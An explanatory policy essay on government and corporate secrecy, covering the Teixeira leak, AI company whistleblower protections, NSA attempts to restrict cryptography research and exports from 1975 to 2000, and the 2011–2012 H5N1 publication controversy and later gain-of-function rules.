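Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. In 2022 and 2023 he posted secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, in a chat group on Discord, a platform popular with video gamers. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, and he had no wrongdoing to report. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

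An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence he did not need for his work and had failed to report it properly. His unit had also encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings to understand the purpose of their work, which made his curiosity look less suspicious. Less overclassification would probably not have stopped him. Much of what he posted was properly classified, and he would have needed a high clearance to maintain the systems even if they had held half as many documents.

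### What four leaks can and cannot prove

| Leak | Did insiders lose respect for the label? | Was access too wide? | Did the leaker lack another outlet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Possibly | No | Partly |
| Manning, 2010 | Possibly | Yes | Partly |
| Snowden, 2013 | Possibly | Yes | Yes for phone records, doubtful for the rest |
| Teixeira, 2023 | Little sign of it | Yes | No, he had no complaint |

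This evidence consists of cases and does not measure a causal effect. Famous leaks are a biased sample, because they leave out excessive secrets that nobody leaked. Most Americans did not hear of the plutonium injections of the 1940s until 1993, although doctors and officials at several institutions had long known about them. Leaks can also occur without excessive secrecy. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union secrets that the Manhattan Project had good reason to protect.

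A better test would compare leak rates at similar agencies that classify different amounts, or at one agency before and after a reform, but nobody has reliable counts of leaks or unnecessary secrets. It is especially hard to test whether a loss of respect for classification causes leaks, because that depends on what people were thinking. Loss of respect may explain carelessness, such as officials taking classified papers home, better than it explains deliberate leaks.

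Most leakers also seem unlike Snowden. Pozen (2013) argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* that senior officials do much of the leaking and tolerate it because it helps them govern. In a mid-1980s survey of current and former senior officials, 42 percent of respondents said they had leaked to the press at least once, although the question was not limited to classified information. Yet the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media since Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917.

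An official might leak to test public reaction to a policy, damage a rival or describe a covert operation without formally acknowledging it. Under President Obama, for example, unnamed officials told reporters about secret drone strikes. Pozen thinks leaders also have a reason to leave some unauthorized leaks unpunished. If prosecutors pursued every unauthorized leak, readers could infer that any leak prosecutors ignored had come from the White House.

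If Pozen is right, overclassification may also cause leaks by officials who are comfortable with the secrecy system and aren't rebelling against it. An official who wants to discuss a needlessly secret policy can leak it in an afternoon, while formal declassification may take months.

Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that officials choose to be so lenient. He argues that prosecutors would drive leakers to foreign publishers if they routinely demanded reporters' records, and that any crackdown brings bad publicity. Experienced observers can also often guess who planted a story from whose interests it serves. Sagar's explanation better fits leaks like Snowden's, since they plainly did not help the officials in charge, while Pozen's better fits the everyday leaks that make up most of the total.

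### Confidentiality at AI companies

AI companies cannot classify information, but they can use contracts to keep employees quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

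In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization. They accepted that employees should try this channel first once it existed, but wanted protection for going public if it failed.

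A California law covers part of this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who warn managers, or state or federal authorities, about a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation.

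But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who comes across the same danger while doing other work would have to rely on weaker general laws. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. When Ziosi (2026) examined the law's first year in *Trust but Verify* in November 2026, California was still working out how to put it into practice. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

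Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The US Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would prohibit retaliation against people, including current and former employees, who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing the bill. The Senate sent it to a committee in May 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

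### What a protected channel must offer

Employees will use an official channel instead of the press only if they think it can fix the problem. Fulbright had the authority to speak but would not risk the Senate's access to classified information, and the surveillance court had already approved the program that Snowden objected to. An employee at an AI company likewise gains little from reporting a danger to the executive who decided to accept it. Reports should go to someone outside that executive's chain of command who understands the technology and can demand documents or require changes.

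It should also accept warnings about dangers that are still legal. The phone-records program had a court's approval when Snowden exposed it, and AI laws are far behind what models can do. An employee should need only a reasonable belief that the public faces a serious danger, because requiring proof that the company broke the law would exclude many of the most useful warnings.

An employee needs clear permission to share confidential details with the people who run the reporting channel. No nondisclosure agreement should override that permission. The recipients must be able to protect what they receive, because a report about a stolen model or a method for making a pathogen could itself help an attacker. A secure government office could handle such a report far more safely than a newspaper could.

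Protection from retaliation has to work even when the employer gives another reason for punishing someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A law could require the employer to prove that it would have fired the person anyway and let an independent body see the evidence. The protection should also cover shares and severance pay, which companies can use to silence former employees.

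Finally, the reporting channel needs a deadline and a next step if the deadline passes. Under the European Union's whistleblower directive, organizations normally have three months to respond to a report. If neither the employer nor the authorities act in time, the law can protect someone who goes public. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to answer quickly. It could also call for employees to withhold technical details that would help an attacker, so that they could warn the public about an ignored danger without explaining how to cause it.

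## The NSA and public cryptography research, 1975 to 2000

Between 1975 and 2000, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, tried to limit what civilians could publish and sell in cryptography. It failed to stop the research but had more success slowing the spread of strong encryption products. However, the export limits it supported left weaknesses in internet software that researchers were still finding in 2015.

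### What the researchers had found

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by sending a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which removes this requirement. Each person has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Most online purchases and bank transactions now depend on public-key cryptography.

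Diffie and Hellman's own method lets two strangers agree on a secret while someone listens. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. Alice privately picks 3, works out 2³ = 8 and sends Bob the 8. Bob privately picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends Alice the remainder, 5. Alice then works out 5³ = 125, divides by 11 and gets a remainder of 4. Bob works out 8⁴ = 4,096, divides by 11 and also gets 4, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 2, 11, 8 and 5 but neither private number. She could find the private numbers by trial and error here, but if the numbers were hundreds of digits long, that would take longer than the age of the universe.

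In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised another public-key method, RSA. To break it, an attacker has to find the two large prime numbers whose product forms the public key.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains why public cryptography research worried the government. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn something that helped them attack American ones. Some American code machines were more than thirty years old, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030, so a discovery could do damage for decades. But businesses were starting to move money and records electronically, and too much secrecy could stop them from getting the good encryption they needed to protect themselves.

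### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that presenting some of the papers without government approval could break the law on arms exports, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but a journalist at *Science* soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The institute held the conference anyway. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back the presenters if prosecutors acted, but no prosecutors did.

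A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. A declassified NSA history agrees, but it also describes him promoting the idea inside the agency, which "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

Patent law gave the government a stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defense agency advises that disclosure would harm national security. Unlike ordinary classification, this secrecy order can cover an invention made at home with the inventor's own money.

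In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device, six months after his university applied to patent it. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described it to anyone except federal agents. The Patent Office did not tell him the reason for the order, how long it would last or how to appeal.

The other order covered a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had invented for telephones and CB radios. Time magazine reported that it cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, which they refused. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal account of the NSA's debate over the order. The research staff and the staff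 who protected American communications both opposed it. One official thought it was "too late to try to close the door", because so many unclassified systems already used the technique. The codebreakers wanted the order, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security".

Inman faced no consequences for the secrecy orders until both inventors protested in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October.

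Most inventors cannot attract that much attention. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 5,520 secrecy orders were in effect across all subjects at the end of fiscal year 2014. Agencies had imposed 97 that year and lifted 22. By the end of fiscal year 2020, the total had reached 5,915. Some of these inventions surely need protection, but old orders accumulate when agencies impose them four times as often as they lift them.

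### Inman's appeal for restraint

Inman's senior staff gave him three options. One was to do nothing, which some of the codebreakers preferred because they thought any public debate would prompt foreign governments to buy better equipment. Philosophers would now call this risk an attention hazard. Inman first tried another option, a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress was trying to loosen trade controls at the time, and the bill made no progress.

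Persuasion was the NSA's remaining option. At the University of California, Berkeley, Inman spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until a vice chancellor asked the faculty to suppose that he was telling the truth and say how they would deal with the problem. The discussion became more useful after that. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by any NSA director. He warned that uncontrolled publication could seriously damage the country, and asked researchers to help find a compromise.

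The American Council on Education then set up a study group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper but rejected it, partly because it could not tell how much secrecy the NSA needed. Its members had not asked for the security clearances that would have let them find out. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the NSA was weighing a stricter version of compulsory review for AI work on cryptography, with security clearances and a first look at findings.

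In 1981 the group proposed voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to submit a paper or accept a change. Davida cast the group's only vote against the proposal. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes.

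By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA raised concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with the resolution. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the agency had asked for only a few changes in the years since, with no apparent lasting effect on academic research. The NSA also helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's patent applications.

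So the review did little harm, but it is harder to tell whether it did any good, because authors who expected objections could publish without asking. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since journals received papers at the same time as its reviewers. The scheme suited an unusually small field. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency checking them knew the subject as well as they did.

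The government had more leverage over researchers who wanted its money. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation that work proposed by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security if they published it, and the NSA offered to discuss funding them itself. The foundation kept funding both men. But if a result might need to be classified, it required Adleman to hold the result back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones.

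According to the National Research Council, the voluntary review still existed in 1996 but mattered less. Cryptography had become an international subject, and a researcher in Israel or Belgium had no reason to consult the NSA. The agency also had a better tool in export controls, which did not depend on anyone's cooperation.

### The British secret that lasted 27 years

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. A wartime paper from Bell Labs helped James Ellis realize in 1970 that it was possible. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA, and by 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, had found the method that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption" and classified it.

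Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes how the agencies watched outsiders catch up. In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference but had no working method. In July Ellis wrote a classified paper arguing that they had little idea how to find one, but they found one a month later. In October an NSA official concluded in a memo that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

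NSA staff read Rivest's grant application before RSA appeared, but its wording was so general that they returned it without comment. Researchers often cannot say in advance what they will discover, so a reviewer who reads only proposals may miss the most important results.

GCHQ kept its discovery secret for another 21 years. In 1982 Diffie traveled to Cheltenham, where the agency is based, took Ellis to a pub and asked him how he had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis answered, "that is what you did". GCHQ announced the discovery in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

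Britain gained at most two to four years in which others did not know the methods. It's not clear that Britain used them in that time, since the arithmetic was slow on the computers of the early 1970s. After 1976 secrecy protected only the fact that GCHQ had invented the methods first, from which rivals might have learned something about how advanced it was. The harm from secrecy was probably modest too. Ellis and his colleagues lost credit, Britain lost the chance of valuable patents, and the public waited a few years longer for an invention that few people could yet have used.

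Officials had expected much worse from publication. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler wrote that "many dangers lie ahead" and that the agency's technical advantage would certainly erode. Bomgardner, writing for the agency's own history center, says that the NSA continued to do its job successfully, often with help from academics. He has an obvious reason to describe his agency as successful, and most records that would show what it lost are classified. But Inman also changed his mind. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him telling Stanford's alumni magazine that he should have asked how soon the new systems would be available instead of worrying about damage to intelligence collection.

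### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept to themselves

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which set computing standards for the federal government, asked companies to propose a cipher for unclassified data. IBM had already developed one called Lucifer and supplied it to Lloyds Bank to protect cash machines. The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, a security clearance and worked with him on an improved version, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

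Some NSA staff opposed helping IBM because a good public cipher would eventually reach foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently learned that Soviet spies were intercepting telephone calls from the US government and defense companies on a large scale, and its leaders decided that protecting American communications mattered more. The NSA helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except brute force, which means trying every possible key. It also pressed IBM to shorten the key so that an attacker with enough money might be able to break the cipher that way. IBM wanted 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56.

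Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A computer that tried a billion keys per second, far more than any machine of the 1970s could manage, would need these times to try them all:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |

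Academics complained that the cipher's 56-bit key was too short, and some estimated that a machine costing about $9 million could break it. They also suspected that its substitution tables, which replace one group of bits with another, contained a hidden trap door, because IBM and the NSA would not explain the tables' design. A Senate committee cleared the NSA in 1977, but many researchers remained unconvinced.

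The explanation began to emerge in 1990, when two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the coded versions. Differences that turn up more often than they would by chance reveal parts of the key. The method worked well against several ciphers but poorly against DES. Even their best version, published later, needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break DES.

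In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's original team, explained that IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept the reasons for its design secret, because disclosing them would have revealed a powerful way to attack other countries' ciphers.

| | British public-key methods | Differential cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|
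| Secret discovery | 1970 to 1974 | By 1974 |
| Outsiders publish | 1976 and 1977 | 1990 |
| Insiders admit they knew | 1997 | 1994 |
| Who could benefit in the meantime | Governments | Governments and everyone who used DES |

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, perhaps because fewer civilians were looking for it than for a solution to the problem of sharing keys. Anyone building a computer network could see that problem, but hardly anyone outside government broke ciphers for a living. More importantly, defenders often need a repair more than an explanation, and IBM's design of DES protected the banks that used it without their having to know that the attack existed.

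The arrangement still had drawbacks. People who designed other ciphers did not know to guard against differential cryptanalysis. In 1987, for example, Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very vulnerable to it. IBM also could not answer the accusation about a trap door, although the truth would have cleared the company. Secrecy may have let the NSA use the attack to read foreign messages for years, but the agency has published no evidence of how much it gained.

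The critics were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys. The NSA had deliberately left the cipher's users exposed to this well-understood attack, even though it had protected them from another they had never heard of.

### Export limits and the weaknesses they left

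Export law gave the government more control over products than it ever had over research. In the mid-1990s, a company generally needed a State Department license to export software with encryption keys longer than 40 bits, and the NSA strongly influenced whether the company got one. For RSA keys, which have to be much longer to give the same protection, the usual limit was 512 bits. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weaker version too.

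A 40-bit key did not protect much. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break one that protected a Netscape web session, using spare time on about 120 computers. Foreign customers could also buy stronger products elsewhere. The NSA's history cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 products in 33 countries.

In 1993 the government offered companies a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but with a copy of each key kept for law enforcement. The NSA classified the chip's algorithm, so outsiders could not check it freely. Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan. The government still adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few people bought the chip. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the part that gave police access while keeping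 the strong encryption.

The controls were also hard to reconcile with free speech. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a book of encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs. Daniel J. Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had asked in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a license as an arms dealer. He sued in 1995, and the next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment. She later found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials could block publication without clear standards or deadlines and without having to justify themselves promptly to a judge.

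A panel of three appeal judges upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. Like the magazine that published the secret of the hydrogen bomb, he was able to publish without a final ruling on whether the government could have stopped him.

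Under the 2000 rules, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Lawsuits contributed to the change, but software companies were also losing sales, and *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) records that the NSA had come to support looser controls by the late 1990s.

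Web servers kept the weak "export" options for years afterward so that old browsers could still connect. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could ask the site for a 512-bit export key, and faulty software in many browsers would accept it even though the user had requested strong encryption. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. The NSA's own website was vulnerable. Two months later another group announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method. Because so many servers used the same 512-bit number, attackers could do most of the computation once and then break individual connections to 7 percent of the million most popular secure websites.

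The researchers demonstrated these attacks but did not catch criminals using them, so nobody knows how much harm the attacks did. The limits had probably helped the NSA in the 1990s by delaying strong encryption abroad. But repealing the rules could not remove the weak options from millions of computers.

### Research must be classified or open

Cryptography was one part of a wider dispute in the early 1980s about whether Soviet agents were getting military technology from American universities. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to investigate. The Corson report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. According to the National Research Council's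 summary, the panel warned that pursuing security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security.

Corson's panel wanted most university research to be completely open and a small part of it classified. It accepted lighter restrictions in a narrow gray area, but only for a technology that met all of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, with little time between basic science and practical use.
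- It has direct military uses, or it has both military and civilian uses and involves methods of production.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it soon.
- The United States is the only source, or other friendly countries that have it protect it equally well.

Officials forget the last condition most often, because it requires them to ask whether they alone control the secret. Public-key cryptography would probably have failed this condition within a few years, as researchers abroad took up the subject.

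President Reagan went further in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which left out the gray area. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind, the government must classify it. Otherwise, officials may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except where a federal statute applies.

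This rule requires officials who want to restrict a paper to use the formal system, and rules out the vague labels that agencies have attached to other unclassified documents. But its large exception for existing laws leaves export controls and the Atomic Energy Act in place. The directive also does not cover work that companies fund themselves. It offers little help with a result that becomes dangerous only after the research is finished, when drafts may already have circulated and many of the researchers may lack clearances.

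NSDD-189 is still in force, although agencies have sometimes ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, some Pentagon offices added restrictions to unclassified research contracts. In June 2008 a senior defense official ordered the offices to stop, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. The Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) takes its definition of fundamental research from the directive.

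The same document shows how the government now tries to protect research without classifying it. The department will not fund a university project that involves working with an organization on any of more than a dozen lists, many of them aimed at Chinese companies and institutions. It also examines researchers' foreign funding, patents and co-authors over the previous five years. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for more vetting of this kind and for agencies to reduce overclassification that keeps experts out of national security work. These rules restrict who may take part in a project but leave the results open, so a Chinese laboratory barred from the research can still read the paper.

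## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US government had funded both studies, but when the teams tried to publish, it asked them to leave out the details.

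Openness is harder to defend here than in cryptography. A company can often fix faulty software in weeks, but when a new flu strain appeared in 2009, manufacturers needed about six months to produce a vaccine, and most American doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

### A request without legal force

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of experts that advises the US government, read both papers in autumn 2011 and recommended publishing their conclusions but not the details. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains its reasoning. The main result was valuable because nobody had previously known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but the board feared that the details would let someone else make such a virus.

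The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the recommendation on December 20 in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The agency could not enforce the request, but *Science* and *Nature* both held their papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP also reported, in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, that a member of Fouchier's team said the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

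The government also promised to find a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them, according to official statements collected in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012). Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks were the obvious candidates. But American law had no suitable category for a paper that was neither public nor classified:

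- Export controls exempt fundamental research because researchers intend to publish it. A paper with deliberately withheld details might lose the exemption, and sending it to foreign scientists could then require a license.
- If a federal agency held the full papers, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would need a legal reason to refuse.
- Classification would have solved the second problem but shut out most of the foreign experts who needed the details. Fouchier's team had also done its work in the Netherlands, beyond the reach of an American secrecy stamp.

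President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 had deliberately left little room between classified and open research, so nobody had prepared for a result that foreign doctors might need but the general public did not. In March 2012 the board was still calling for a system of controlled sharing.

On December 30, 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the new research could undermine an agreement, made that year, under which countries share flu viruses in return for better access to vaccines and other benefits. A country that supplies virus samples has less reason to keep doing so if the US government decides who may read the results.

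### A pause and an export license

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible. The pause ended up lasting a year and covered new experiments but not the two finished papers. It worked because few laboratories did this research and the leading ones had agreed to it.

Meanwhile, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his revised paper to *Science*, citing European Union rules meant to stop the spread of weapons technology. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research, but he applied under protest and received the license in late April. His medical center then challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need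 a license to publish such work. As with the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, the paper was published and the legal question remained open.

### The board reverses itself

The WHO brought together flu experts and officials in February 2012. They heard unpublished data and clarifications from the authors, and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on March 29 and 30. It questioned both men and received a classified security briefing.

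The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that both spread through the air and remained highly lethal. If the paper had described how to make such a virus, they would have wanted that information left out.

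The six dissenters read the same paper and concluded that it did give dangerous help. They thought Fouchier's viruses appeared as harmful as the original strain, which was often fatal in people. So the reviewers disagreed partly about a scientific fact, not only about how much risk to accept. A rule requiring reviewers to withhold "dangerous" results would not have resolved that disagreement.

Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports that the NIH's director and the health secretary agreed on April 20 that both papers should appear in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The restriction had lasted five to seven months.

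### What the details were worth

The board's majority argued that laboratories tracking flu in birds and pigs could watch for the mutations and use them to judge which strains were most threatening. This could also help governments choose vaccine strains and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. The dissenters replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also doubted that surveillance was fast enough to catch a dangerous virus before it spread.

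Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, pointed out that the new virus was sensitive to antiviral drugs and to certain vaccine candidates, so knowledge of it might speed up treatments. But a shortened paper could have reported that sensitivity, along with the finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. The case for full publication depends on the benefits of the details it would have left out, and those benefits were less certain.

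The virologist Vincent Racaniello thought a list of approved readers would leave out the people most likely to make progress. Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, quotes his argument that the best experiments often come from "scientific unknowns" who see a problem afresh. The need-to-know rule had the same weakness before September 11. Still, an unknown scientist could apply to join the list.

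Critics also said redaction would achieve little because others could reconstruct the missing details. The board itself acknowledged that both teams had used well-known techniques, and Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. A skilled flu laboratory could probably have filled the gaps, but a less skilled group might have failed or taken years, so redaction could still have reduced the danger from amateurs and small terrorist groups. It could not hide the most basic hint, that the experiment was possible, and the dispute publicized it worldwide.

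### Fourteen years without known misuse

Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. This is limited evidence in favor of publication, because biological attacks are extremely rare whatever scientists publish. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) says the near absence of such attacks "has no good explanation". It suggests possible reasons, including a stronger taboo than people assume and the appeal of simpler weapons.

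Suppose, using invented numbers, that publication tripled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The chance of fourteen years without an attack would fall only from about 99 percent to 96 percent, so fourteen quiet years are little evidence of which yearly chance is correct. Yet if an attack would kill ten million people, the added risk would average 20,000 deaths a year. A quiet period is stronger evidence against much larger risks. If publication had raised the yearly chance to 20 percent, the chance of fourteen quiet years would be about 4 percent.

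The benefits are nearly as hard to measure. Flu laboratories now routinely check H5N1 samples for signs of adaptation to mammals, but the checks draw on many studies, so it is hard to say how much these two papers added.

### Stopping the experiment instead of the paper

The board complained in 2012 that the worst time to discover a danger was after a manuscript was finished. The US government issued a policy that March directing agencies to look for such problems while research was under way, and it has revised its rules several times since. The latest version, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, replaced the earlier ones on July 20, 2026.

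The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven include making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it infects, so the government probably could not fund the 2011 experiments today. Projects that might fall under the ban go to a single review body, which should respond within 90 days and must report publicly each year on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern. The funding agencies set up this body, and officials sit on it alongside scientific experts, so it is less independent than the policy's "independent third-party" label suggests.

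Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy includes much less about publication. Journals "should consider" extra review for risky papers, and a funded project's safety plan can include warning a journal before submission.

Stopping an experiment avoids the problem of sharing its results selectively. But vaccine designers never learn what the experiment would have shown, and officials have to predict the danger before anyone has done the work. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would impede responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

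Even some scientists who want tighter rules think the wording is too vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said it could be too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions continue until agencies issue their own guidance and the review body is in place. The policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

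The ban covers only federally funded work and places few limits on AI. Researchers may develop biological AI models, and even use them to design new agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution "of concern". The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. A White House group will monitor the field, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

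### Limiting the data that AI models learn from

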